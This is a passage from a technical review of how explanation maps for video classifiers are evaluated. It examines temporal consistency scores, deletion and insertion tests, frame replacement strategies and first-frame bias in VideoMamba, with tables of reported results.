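| Grad-CAM++ | 35.1 | 58.3 | 17.4 | 74.8 |
| Extremal Perturbation (video version) | 63.8 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
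| STEP | 63.8 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| F-EP | 67.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 71.0 |

These numbers measure overlap with the actor rather than consistency, because the formula never compares one frame with another. Shuffling the frames, along with their maps and boxes, would leave the score unchanged. The formula also doesn't penalize bright pixels outside the box, so a map that was bright everywhere would get the highest possible score. A map that perfectly tracked the actor with a single dot in every frame would score close to zero. The 0.4% for plain gradients therefore partly reflects how few pixels those maps highlight, and is weak evidence that they flicker. STEP and Extremal Perturbation tie at 63.8% on R(2+1)D even though STEP has the extra smoothness penalty.

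F-EP's lead also depends on its settings. With $r_l=0.7$ and no fast waves, it scored 67.8% on EPIC-Kitchens objects, compared with 61.0% for STEP. Its score was 62.7% at $r_l=0.6$ and 63.5% at $r_l=0.8$.

### Correlation between neighbouring frames

Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, compared explanations of successive frames, though with image classifiers and artificial videos. They used software to turn photographs into 150-frame clips in which a virtual camera zooms in by a factor of 1.5 and then back out. The scale changes by well under 1% per frame, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For each of five pairs of frames per clip, they computed an explanation map for each frame and took the rank correlation between the two maps. All the maps for a clip explained the class that the model had assigned to its first frame.

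Most of the maps were very steady. With the convolutional network ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM (two relatives of Grad-CAM) averaged 0.987, and Grad-CAM averaged 0.961. Guided backpropagation, which produces much finer maps, reached only 0.592. The network mattered as much as the method. XGrad-CAM, another relative, matched Grad-CAM on ResNet50 but fell to 0.07 on both transformers tested. So saliency maps for image networks flicker only with some combinations of network and method.

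Raatikainen and Rahtu concluded that sufficient stability seems to be a prerequisite for accuracy, by which they mean the share of a map's weight that lies on the labelled object. Their ResNet50 results fit this conclusion poorly. Guided backpropagation, the least stable method, put 24.5% of its weight on the object, while Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM, the most stable, put about 20% there.

Their second test used a bigger change and corrected for it. They cropped a photograph, enlarged the crop to full size and computed a new map. Then they cropped and enlarged the *original* map in the same way and correlated the two. If $e$ is the explanation method, $t$ the crop, $x$ the photograph and $c$ the class, the score is

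$$\mathrm{corr}\big(t(e(x,c)),\; e(t(x),c)\big)$$

Grad-CAM still scored 0.878 on ResNet50. On the transformer ViT-B/32, its score fell from 0.966 in the zoom test to 0.669, so its near-perfect consistency under tiny changes did not hold under moderate ones.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to video models. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) distinguishes smoothness, which concerns variation within a single explanation of one input, from robustness, which concerns variation across different inputs.

 

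The zoom test measures robustness, because an image classifier treats two neighbouring frames as separate inputs. A video classifier takes all 16 frames at once, so the maps for those frames are parts of one explanation. The correlation of 0.96 for ResNet50 does not show whether those maps vary smoothly from frame to frame.

### Four measures on heart ultrasound

The most careful measurements on video come from Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*. Their models outline the left ventricle in EchoNet-Dynamic videos and do not classify anything. One is a 2D U-Net, which processes each frame separately. The other, a ConvLSTM U-Net, combines five frames to outline the ventricle in the middle one. Noh and Chan applied Grad-CAM to both and scored the maps $H_1,\dots,H_T$, with $T=5$, in four ways. Two of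 the measures are the correlation between neighbouring maps and the distance in pixels that the map's centre of mass $\mathbf{c}_t$ moves:

$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1}),\qquad M=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert \mathbf{c}_{t+1}-\mathbf{c}_t\rVert_2,\qquad \mathbf{c}_t=\frac{\sum_{u}H_t(u)\,u}{\sum_{u}H_t(u)}$$

The sums over $u$ cover every pixel position in the frame. The other two measures are the share of the map's weight that lies inside the ventricle $S_t$, and the overlap between the brightest regions $B_t$ of neighbouring maps, where $B_t$ covers the top 20% of values:

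$$\mathrm{Overlap}_t=\frac{\sum_{u}H_t(u)\,S_t(u)}{\sum_{u}H_t(u)},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_t=\frac{|B_t\cap B_{t+1}|}{|B_t\cup B_{t+1}|}$$

They repeated everything with the five frames at different spacings, from adjacent frames to every tenth frame, on 2,552 test videos. In the ConvLSTM network's intermediate layers, neighbouring maps barely resembled each other. Their correlation was 0.09 to 0.18 before the network combined the frames and 0.19 to 0.31 just after, and the centre of mass moved by 11 to 23 pixels per step. The final explanations, which came from a layer near the output, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.997, and their centre of mass moved by less than 2 pixels per step.

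Noh and Chan acknowledge that they cannot tell what the low numbers mean. The intermediate layers may change from frame to frame because that is how the network gathers information over time, or Grad-CAM may be unstable there. None of the four measures distinguishes between these possibilities.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the maps were produced. The five intermediate maps come from a single run, and each relates one frame to the outline of the middle frame. The network may take different information from each frame, so there is little reason for these maps to look alike. To get five final maps, Noh and Chan ran the network five times, centred on a different frame each time, so each map explains the outline of its own frame. The ventricle moves little between frames, so a map that follows its outline will also move little.

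The 2D U-Net has no access to other frames, yet its maps for adjacent frames still correlated at 0.991. A high score therefore does not indicate that a model uses time, or that an explanation captures how it does. With the same network and method, the correlation fell to 0.890 between maps taken every tenth frame, so results from studies with different frame rates are not comparable. Which network has the steadier maps also depends on the measure. At every spacing, the ConvLSTM network scores higher on correlation, while the 2D U-Net scores higher on overlap of the brightest regions.

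### Why a fixed map gets a perfect score

Suppose, for example, that a classifier relies entirely on a ball that covers 8 by 8 pixels in a frame of 112 by 112, and the ball moves 8 pixels to the right in each frame. One explanation marks the ball exactly, while another marks a square of the same size at the centre of every frame, whatever the clip or the model.

The fixed map has a correlation of 1, an overlap of 1 and no movement. For the correct map, the squares in neighbouring frames touch but do not overlap, so the overlap is 0 and the centre of mass moves 8 pixels. If $p$ is the share of the frame that the ball covers, the correlation is

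$$\frac{0-p^2}{p(1-p)}=-\frac{p}{1-p}\approx-0.005,\qquad p=\frac{64}{12{,}544}$$

The useless map gets a better score than the correct map on all three measures. If the ball moved only 2 pixels per frame, the correct map's overlap would be (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6 and its correlation about 0.75. These scores change a lot only because the ball is slower.

Checking whether the map falls on the right object is of limited use, because people tend to film things in the middle of the frame. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) included a fixed centre map as a control in tests on Something-Something V2. The control's brightest point fell inside an annotated box in 70% of frames, compared with 66% for Layer-CAM.

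The size of the highlighted area also affects how consistent explanations appear. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, scored explanations of two deepfake detectors. For fake videos, the highlighted regions in consecutive frames overlapped by 0.82 for Xception, which examines faces, and by 0.76 for VGG11, which examines optical flow. They also report a "temporal consistency score" of 0.43 for Xception and 0.86 for VGG11, but the formula for that score is the average share of the picture that the map highlights. Two unrelated random masks that each cover a share $p$ of the picture overlap by about $p/(2-p)$. With $p=0.86$ that is 0.76, the same as VGG11's measured overlap. With $p=0.43$ it is 0.27, far below Xception's 0.82. If the formula matches what Solopova and colleagues computed, only the Xception overlap is evidence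 of consistency.

### Correcting for motion

An obvious repair is to move each map along with the picture before comparing it with the next one. Hiley and colleagues suggested in 2019 that explanations should make use of optical flow, and Noh and Chan list a comparison with it as future work. If $W_t$ shifts a map according to the flow from frame $t$ to frame $t+1$, the corrected correlation is

$$C_{\text{flow}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}\big(W_t(H_t),\,H_{t+1}\big)$$

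In the ball example, the correct map now scores 1 if the flow estimate is right. The correction also detects a map that drifts smoothly across a motionless scene. *SASVi* (2025), a paper on outlining objects in surgical videos, gives this case as a reason for using flow.

The fixed map is harder to detect. If the background is still, the flow there is zero, so a square that stays on the background keeps its perfect score unless the camera moves. Flow also cannot help when the model really switches from one piece of evidence to another. If a tennis classifier relies first on the racket and later on the ball, a faithful map has to jump between them, and flow cannot account for that jump because nothing in the picture moves from the racket to the ball.

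It is also uncertain how much of the measured change the correction would remove. The closest figure comes from drone footage, where *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured how often a model's label for a pixel changed between frames. Correcting for the camera's movement, using known depth and camera position, reduced the rate from 30.25% to 26.24%. The proportion may be quite different for heat maps, because these were predicted labels, not explanations.

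### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

Lin and colleagues concede that a faithful explanation may be inconsistent over time, and that a more consistent one may be less faithful. They note that video models may not attend to the main object in every frame, for reasons such as shot changes. In one of their examples, the model's confidence was 1.0 on the parts of the video that Extremal Perturbation kept and 0.85 on those that the smoother F-EP mask kept.

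In Lin and colleagues' results on TSM, Grad-CAM++ preserved the most accuracy but had a consistency score of only 17.4%. They attribute this to UCF101, where a model can often identify the activity from the scene without using the person. If they are right, F-EP's high score comes from highlighting the person when the model was using the scene. In EPIC-Kitchens, the labelled object is missing from some frames, but F-EP highlights something in every frame, so it picks out other objects in those frames.

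Research on still images supports the same conclusion. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth explanations by explaining a simplified substitute for the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that reducing an explanation's sensitivity as far as possible, with no other constraint, produces a trivial explanation that is the same for every input.

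Still, consistency and accuracy can improve together. On R(2+1)D, F-EP beat Extremal Perturbation on both. Trędowicz and colleagues' results suggest why. They measured contiguity, the share of highlighted cells that touch another highlighted cell, which is a rough proxy for smoothness. They also ran a removal test, in which a higher value of insertion AUC minus deletion AUC indicates a more faithful map. They applied these measures to explanations of VideoMamba, which scans a clip's patches in sequence. One of the methods they compared, MambaLRP, passes relevance backwards through models of this type.

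| Map (Something-Something V2) | Contiguity | Insertion minus deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | −0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.217 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.77 | 0.302 |
| MambaLRP | 0.87 | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.90 | 0.390 |
| Fixed centre | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Faithfulness rises with contiguity up to MambaLRP, presumably because noise lowers both scores. Beyond that point faithfulness falls, and the perfectly contiguous map is less faithful than the map from any real method. Six maps on one dataset cannot establish a general curve, but they fit the idea that smoothing helps by removing noise until it starts to remove real evidence too.

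A mathematical argument for smoothing comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). If an explanation $\Phi$ changes much faster than the model $f$ it explains, it must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. Averaging the explanations of nearby inputs $z$, with weights $k(x,z)$, can therefore make it both steadier and more faithful:

$$\Phi_k(f,x)=\int \Phi(f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

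This average runs over slightly altered copies of the whole input, whereas STEP and F-EP smooth across neighbouring frames. The difference matters when a model relies on a single frame, say the ninth. The maps for the altered copies should all highlight the ninth frame, so averaging them preserves the abrupt change at that frame. Smoothing across frames spreads the highlight to the eighth and tenth, so a viewer sees evidence in frames the model did not use.

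## Tests that remove pixels or frames

Consistency scores don't distinguish a faithful map from a fixed square in the middle of every frame. Researchers usually check faithfulness with a removal test, which doesn't require anyone to draw boxes or decide what the model should look at. But the test has to replace whatever it hides with something, and no replacement for a whole frame of video is neutral.

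### Deletion and insertion step by step

A saliency map ranks every pixel in the clip. A deletion test cuts this ranking into equal steps, replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, and runs the target model after each step until nothing of the clip is left. An insertion test starts with everything replaced and restores the pixels in the same order. In the notation of *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, $H^{(l)}$ is 1 for the pixels visible at step $l$ and 0 for the others, and $\bar X$ supplies the replacements:

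$$\tilde X^{(l)} = H^{(l)}\odot X + (1-H^{(l)})\odot \bar X,\qquad F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Phi_c\big(\tilde X^{(l)}\big)$$

$F$ is the average confidence over the $L$ steps, which approximates the area under the curve (AUC). A good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC.

Suppose a model's confidence in "archery" is 0.90 on the full clip and 0.05 on an empty one. The table gives invented five-step curves for a good map and a random ranking. The area under each curve is 0.2 times the sum of its values, with the first and last counted at half weight.

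| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good map | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Deletion, random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |
| Insertion, good map | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.705 |
| Insertion, random | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.515 |

The random ranking gets the same area both times, because removing a random 20% leaves a random 80%. For a real map, the tests measure different things. The first deletion step removes only the top 20%, which tests whether the model needs that evidence. The first insertion step gives the model only the top 20%, which tests whether that evidence is enough. If either of two near-identical frames is enough for the prediction, insertion confidence jumps as soon as the first one appears, but deletion confidence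 stays high until both are removed.

### What to put in place of a frame

Replacing a frame in a video also changes the apparent movement before and after it, whereas a grey patch on a photograph hides only what it covers. For example, a test might remove the middle three of five frames in which a ball moves 10 pixels to the right per frame.

| Replacement | Ball's position in the five frames | What happens to the motion |
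|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Steady movement to the right |
| Blank frames | 0, none, none, none, 40 | The whole picture vanishes and returns, with the ball elsewhere |
| Blurred frames | 0, about 10, about 20, about 30, 40 | Detail goes, but a faint blob may still move right |
| Shuffled frames | 0, 30, 10, 20, 40 | The ball jerks back and forth |
| Last kept frame, repeated | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | The ball stands still, then jumps |
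| Interpolated frames | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | The original movement comes back |

Vasu and colleagues remove pixels by blurring them, and remove frames by replacing each one with an exact copy of the nearest frame they keep. They reject blank frames because the model never saw such clips in training, shuffled frames because these create movements that never happened, and blends of several frames because these leave ghost images. They describe copying as reducing the temporal dynamics to zero. This is true within a run of copies, but where one run meets the next, the ball's jump from 0 to 40 still shows that it went right.

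That remaining jump can be enough for a model. In one of Wijayasingha's examples from Something-Something V2, two frames were enough for "approaching something with your camera", one with the object far away and one with it close. Repeating frames therefore tests whether the model needs the frames in between, but it tests whether the model needs a change over time only if a single frame is left.

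The idea of freezing part of a clip goes back at least to Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*. They searched for a short, mostly unbroken mask over frames that lowered the class score as far as possible. With a mask value $m_t$ between 0 and 1, each frame becomes

$$\tilde x_t=(1-m_t)\,x_t+m_t\,\tilde x_{t-1}$$

When $m_t=1$, the frame repeats the previous one, and when $m_t=0.5$, it is an equal blend of the original frame and the previous one. A second version reverses the masked frames, so a mask over frames 4 to 8 produces the sequence 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9. Reversal is a cleaner test of order than any kind of removal because it keeps every frame and changes only the order.

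Mänttäri and colleagues reversed whole clips and tested the 3D convolutional network I3D on them. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something V2, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on KTH Actions, which has six classes such as boxing and jogging. A frame test on KTH would therefore reveal little about how a model uses frame order.

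Wijayasingha measured how much five ways of replacing removed frames change a model's output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after. For V-JEPA 2, a video transformer, on Something-Something V2, the divergence in units of $10^{-4}$ was 108 for repeating the previous kept frame, 116 for repeating the next one, 144 for interpolation, 187 for the mean of the kept frames and 190 for blank frames. For MC3-18, a convolutional network, on UCF101, it was about 4 for repeats and interpolation and about 11 for the mean and blank frames.

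Repeated frames disturb the model least, but a small disturbance is not always good, because a replacement that restores the missing information also disturbs the model very little. Wijayasingha makes this objection to interpolation in the MoCKEFA paper. A good interpolation tool can reconstruct where the ball and the hand were from the frames on either side of a gap, which defeats the purpose of removing frames.

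The direction of copying matters too. If a test removes a four-frame shot from the middle of a clip, copying from the past holds the earlier scene for four extra frames, while copying from the future starts the next scene four frames early. MoCKEFA can run the model on both versions and average the outputs, so that neither scene gets all the extra time.

### Doubts about deletion

Deletion and insertion can rank the same explanation methods differently. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, by the group behind STEP (the mask method with an added smoothness penalty), reports that deletion rated random maps above Grad-CAM on average. In one example, removing the top 20% of pixels on the random map lowered the model's confidence more than removing Grad-CAM's top 20%, even though it left the clip easier for a person to recognise. The paper's explanation is that many small, scattered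 holes act like an adversarial attack, so confidence can collapse even if the holes miss all the evidence.

To compare the tests, the paper proposes a reliability score. Let $A_p$ be the list of scores that a test gives to the different methods on clip $p$, $\rho$ the rank correlation between two such lists, and $w_p$ the share of methods that beat a random map on that clip:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho(A_p,A_q)}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

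Insertion was far more reliable than deletion on this measure, whether the patches removed were small squares or superpixels (irregular patches that follow the shapes in the image), so the paper dropped deletion.

The reliability score also has weaknesses. It is a weighted average of correlations, so if only a fifth of the methods beat random on each clip, the weights cancel and $\alpha$ can still be high. The score depends mainly on whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from clip to clip, so a test that always gave large, smooth blobs the best scores would do well.

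Some results suggest that the insertion test favors smooth maps. With R(2+1)D on Something-Something V2, Grad-CAM had an insertion AUC of 0.54, against 0.39 for STEP and 0.11 for a random map, although Grad-CAM's map for this network barely changes over time. The paper suggests that the network relied on regions that continue through the clip, but also notes that smooth maps restore connected regions, which raises the model's confidence sooner. The insertion score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

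A test that requires more computation keeps only the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every clip, then retrains the network on the result so that it isn't tested on clips unlike its training data. On UCF101, STEP clearly outperformed the other methods when 5% or 10% of the pixels remained. But the retrained network is a new model, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

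### Separate masks for appearance and motion

Vasu and colleagues take the opposite view and rely mainly on deletion. Their method fits two masks to a clip of eight frames. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel in every frame and decides what stays sharp and what becomes blurred. The motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame and decides which frames stay and which become copies. For a model that outputs a noun and a verb, such as "plate" and "put down", the search minimises

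$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{n}-\log p_{v}+\lambda_A\mathcal L^{a}_{\text{area}}+\lambda_M\mathcal L^{m}_{\text{area}}+\lambda_S\mathcal L_K+\lambda_D\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}$$

Here $p_n$ and $p_v$ are the model's probabilities for its original noun and verb on the altered clip. The noun term is there to guide the appearance mask and the verb term the motion mask. $\mathcal L_K$ is the smoothness penalty from STEP. The other two penalties are

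$$\mathcal L_{\text{area}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big[\max(0,\;m_{(i)}-t_i)\big]^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}(1-M_{m,t})\,\bar M_{a,t}$$

In the area penalty, $m_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest of the mask's $N$ values, and $t_i$ is 1 up to the allowed area and 0 after it. Only values above the target add to the penalty, so a mask can be smaller than the allowed area. STEP's version also penalises values below the target, which pushes the mask to fill the whole allowed area. In the separation penalty, $T$ is the number of frames and $\bar M_{a,t}$ is the average value of the appearance mask in frame $t$. This term discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded, since those pixels never reach the model.

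The evaluation scores appearance by ranking pixels and tracking the model's confidence in the noun, and motion by ranking frames and tracking its confidence in the verb. The table gives the results on EPIC-Kitchens with TSM. Extremal Perturbation and STEP have no frame mask, so Vasu and colleagues also tested versions with one added. The single mask uses the same search without separating appearance from motion.

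| Method | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion | Appearance insertion | Motion insertion | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.18 | – | 0.41 | – | 50.4% |
| Extremal Perturbation with frame mask | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 50.0% |
| STEP | 0.23 | – | 0.57 | – | 66.1% |
| STEP with frame mask | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 70.2% |
| Single mask | 0.22 | – | 0.59 | – | 21.1% |
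| Separate masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 10.3% |

The separate masks had the lowest deletion AUC for both appearance and motion, with far fewer pixels. They kept 24.5% of the frames, about two out of eight. Showing the model only these frames preserved its predicted verb in 98% of clips. Removing them changed the verb in 62% of clips, compared with about 20% for the two other methods with frame masks. This is good evidence that the motion mask finds frames that the model relies on in EPIC-Kitchens.

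Part of the difference in mask size comes from how the baseline, STEP, was set up. It kept 66.1% of the pixels in this comparison, but ran with budgets of 5% to 20% in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*. The separate masks also do not have the best insertion score.

The limit is more serious on Something-Something V2, where the kept frames preserved only 13% of TSM's predictions and 41% of TimeSformer's. With TSM, the mask kept about 22% of the frames, an average of fewer than two out of eight. A single frame leaves a frozen clip, which cannot show an object moving closer or breaking. In a separate run on 50 clips, the motion mask kept 67% of the frames and preserved 46.5% of the predictions, so the result also seems sensitive to the sample or settings.

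Models for this dataset output one label, not a separate noun and verb, so Vasu and colleagues instead add a term that pushes the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. The mask's correlation with the amount of flow is 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it, so the term clearly influences which frames the explanation highlights.

Even with separate noun and verb terms, the masks are not fully independent. On 200 clips from EGTEA Gaze+, a smaller set of first-person cooking videos, Vasu and colleagues compared how strongly each term influenced each mask at the end of the search. The verb's influence on the appearance mask was typically 0.85 times the noun's, and the noun's influence on the motion mask was typically 1.23 times the verb's. Both ratios would be zero if the terms were cleanly separated. A frame may therefore be in the motion mask because it shows the plate clearly,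 which helps identify the noun. Separating the terms still helps, since replacing them with one combined confidence raised motion deletion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.234 to 0.285 on 50 clips.

### Why insertion favours large masks

Vasu and colleagues give a proof that insertion AUC rewards size. It concerns masks that mark each pixel as important or not, with nothing in between. Suppose two such masks rank pixels in the same order, but the first marks a share $a_1$ of the clip and the second a larger share $a_2$. Up to $a_1$, both tests restore the same pixels and the curves are identical. After that, the proof assumes, the first curve stays flat until the last moment, while the second keeps rising at a slope of at least $\sigma$. The gap between them contains a triangle of width $a_2-a_1$ and height $\sigma(a_2-a_1)$, so

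$$\mathrm{AUC}^{(2)}_{\text{ins}}-\mathrm{AUC}^{(1)}_{\text{ins}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

With shares of 10% and 50% and a slope of 0.5, the larger mask gains at least 0.04. In a companion result, mask size does not affect deletion AUC. Once the evidence is gone, confidence is already at its floor, so hiding more background cannot lower it.

The assumptions of the first proof are hard to satisfy together. The proof requires one insertion curve to stay below the other until the final step, but just before that step the two tests have restored nearly the same pixels, so the model should be about equally confident in both.

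An experiment by Vasu and colleagues provides better support. They built artificial masks in which a fixed share of the marked pixels came from a gradient ranking and the rest were random, then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip. When 90% of the marked pixels came from the ranking, insertion AUC rose from 0.314 to 0.505 and deletion AUC fell from 0.242 to 0.218. When only 10% came from the ranking, insertion AUC rose from 0.282 to 0.328 and deletion AUC fell from 0.268 to 0.236. Larger masks did better on both tests, but the effect on insertion was larger by a factor of 1.4 to 6.3. Part of this improvement is not bias, because a larger mask with the same share of ranked pixels also contains more of the pixels that the gradients ranked highly.

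Deletion can reward a mask that keeps almost nothing. When Vasu and colleagues set the separation penalty very low on Something-Something V2, the motion mask collapsed and motion deletion AUC fell to 0.026, which looks excellent because lower is better. But motion insertion AUC was only 0.042, and the kept frames preserved about 4% of predictions. This is probably because the deletion test starts from a clip with the masks already applied. If the model no longer recognises that clip, its confidence is near zero from the first step, so the area under the curve is tiny.

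The same effect may have made the main result on Something-Something V2 look better than it should. The separate masks had the lowest motion deletion AUC of any method there (0.11), but also the lowest motion insertion AUC (0.25). One would expect low confidence on both tests if the altered clips were often unrecognisable.

### "Wash" with almost no motion

Researchers can also use a frame mask to look for shortcuts. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by the verb that TSM predicted and looked for actions with few kept frames and high confidence. "Wash" ranked first, as the motion mask kept an average of only 0.8 frames out of eight while the model's mean confidence in the verb was about 90%. They suggest that the model recognises washing from the sink or running water rather than from hand movement.

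This is plausible, but it is based on five clips. An average of 0.8 also means that the mask kept no frames in at least one of them. The method's formula then replaces the content of every frame with that of another, usually nearby, frame. Because different frames can receive different content, the altered clip may still contain some movement.

Vasu and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis and propose testing it directly by freezing the whole clip on its most informative frame and checking whether the model still answers "wash". If the verb depends on motion, the model's confidence in it should drop. The test needs only one more run of the model per clip, and its result would be much easier to interpret than a mask.

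### Small sets of frames that are enough

Wijayasingha counts a set of frames $S$ as sufficient if the model's confidence falls by no more than a chosen fraction $\tau$ when copies of the frames in $S$ fill the rest of the clip:

$$\frac{\Phi(V)_c-\Phi(V_S)_c}{\Phi(V)_c}\le\tau$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a confidence of 0.90 is allowed to fall to 0.81. The search removes each frame in turn and discards the one whose absence leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until no frames remain, then adds frames back in reverse order until the set is sufficient. For 16 frames, this takes 16 trials, then 15, and so on down to 2, for a total of 135 model runs. To find further sets, the search starts again on the frames that are left.

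For MC3-18 on UCF101 with $\tau=0.1$, the average set had 1.1 frames, so a single frame was usually enough. Accuracy on these sets was 0.84, compared with 0.85 on full clips. TimeSformer on Something-Something V2 needed an average of 2.8 of its 8 frames, with no loss of accuracy.

The same search also ranks the frames, so Wijayasingha compared it with other rankings by insertion AUC:

| Ranking | UCF101, MC3-18 | UCF101, R3D-18 | Something-Something V2, V-JEPA 2 | Something-Something V2, TimeSformer |
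|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward search | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random order | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Attention (STAA) | – | – | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The backward search performs best in every comparison, but it has an unfair advantage because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that insertion AUC measures. At every step it picks the set of frames on which the model is most confident, and insertion AUC is the model's average confidence on those same sets, with the same kind of filler.

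Comparing the other rankings with random order avoids this problem. On Something-Something V2, Grad-CAM and STAA did worse than random with both models, so frames picked at random would have given the model better evidence than frames picked using either heat map.

The two methods may still have scored individual frames correctly. Random frames tend to be spread across the clip, so the first few usually include frames from near the beginning and the end. If a method gives high scores to a run of neighbouring frames, the first few will be nearly identical and will show little change. Grad-CAM did well with MC3-18 on UCF101, where one frame is usually enough. Even if its individual scores were right, its top frames on Something-Something V2 were a poor summary of the information the model needed.

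Sampled Shapley values did no better than random, although Price and Damen had found that exact and closely approximated values were clearly better than Grad-CAM. The poor result could be due to too few samples or to the way Shapley values split credit among similar frames.

A second table in Wijayasingha's results is too unreliable to use. It compares how well equally small sets from each method preserve the model's confidence, but its rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer are identical to four decimal places for all eight methods. Two different models would not produce that, so at least one row must be wrong. The average set sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 also match at all six thresholds, even though the models ran on different datasets.

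The sets can still be useful for examining a single mistake. V-JEPA 2 labelled one clip "stuffing something into something" when the person was only pretending and took the object back out. The sets that supported the wrong label came mostly from early in the clip. When Wijayasingha searched for frames that supported the right label, the resulting set included the moment the object came back out, and the probability of the right label rose from 0.09 to 0.91. A rise was likely because the search selects frames that raise that probability, but the result shows that the model could recognise the pretence from frames it already had.

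### Scan order in VideoMamba

VideoMamba's sequential scan makes credit between frames especially easy to distort. The network carries a running state $h$ that shrinks by a factor $\bar a_s$ at each step and then takes in the new patch's contribution $b_s$. At the last position $s^*$, where the classifier reads the result, the state is a sum with one term per patch:

$$h_{s^*}=\sum_{s}q_s,\qquad q_s=\Big[\prod_{r=s+1}^{s^*}\bar a_r\Big]\odot b_s$$

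The scan that matters for the classifier runs backwards through the clip, so the first frame enters last and its contribution fades least. If the state kept 80% of its content from one frame to the next, the first frame's contribution would arrive almost intact, while the sixteenth frame's would shrink to $0.8^{15}$ of its original size, or about 3.5%. A method that measures the size of contributions will therefore tend to favour the first frame, whatever it shows.

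Trędowicz and colleagues found this tendency in every baseline they tested. On 300 Kinetics-400 clips with the small version of VideoMamba, the first frame had the highest score in 86.7% of clips for Layer-CAM and 67.0% for MambaLRP, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. On clips of pure noise made for Something-Something V2 models, MambaLRP's scores still tended to fall from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number.

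Their own method, READ, computes the terms $q_s$ directly from one ordinary run of the model. It measures how far each term pushes the class score up or down, then adds the results over the network's layers. The total is only approximate because later layers change the output of earlier ones. READ also returns credit to neighbouring patches that the network mixed together before the scan, and reduces the score of places where scores differ between layers. For frame scores, it partly divides out what any content in that position could have contributed. The first frame then scored highest in 28.0% of the Kinetics clips, and the correlation between READ's scores and frame number was 0.07 on noise.

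The preference for the first frame, which Trędowicz and colleagues treat as a bias of the explanations, may partly be a property of the model. If early frames do fade less, changing the first frame could change the prediction more, and a faithful map should reflect that. The removal tests do not settle this. On Something-Something V2, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 35.7% of clips, compared with 6.7% for READ, yet its frame ranking was better.

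### READ against the centre and random controls

The comparison again includes two controls, the fixed centre map and a random map. The table gives insertion AUC minus deletion AUC for the small VideoMamba, first for rankings of whole frames and then for rankings of patches within each frame. COIN is a set of instructional videos.

| Map | Frames: Something-Something V2 | Frames: Kinetics-400 | Frames: COIN | Patches: Something-Something V2 | Patches: Kinetics-400 | Patches: COIN |
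|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Fixed centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

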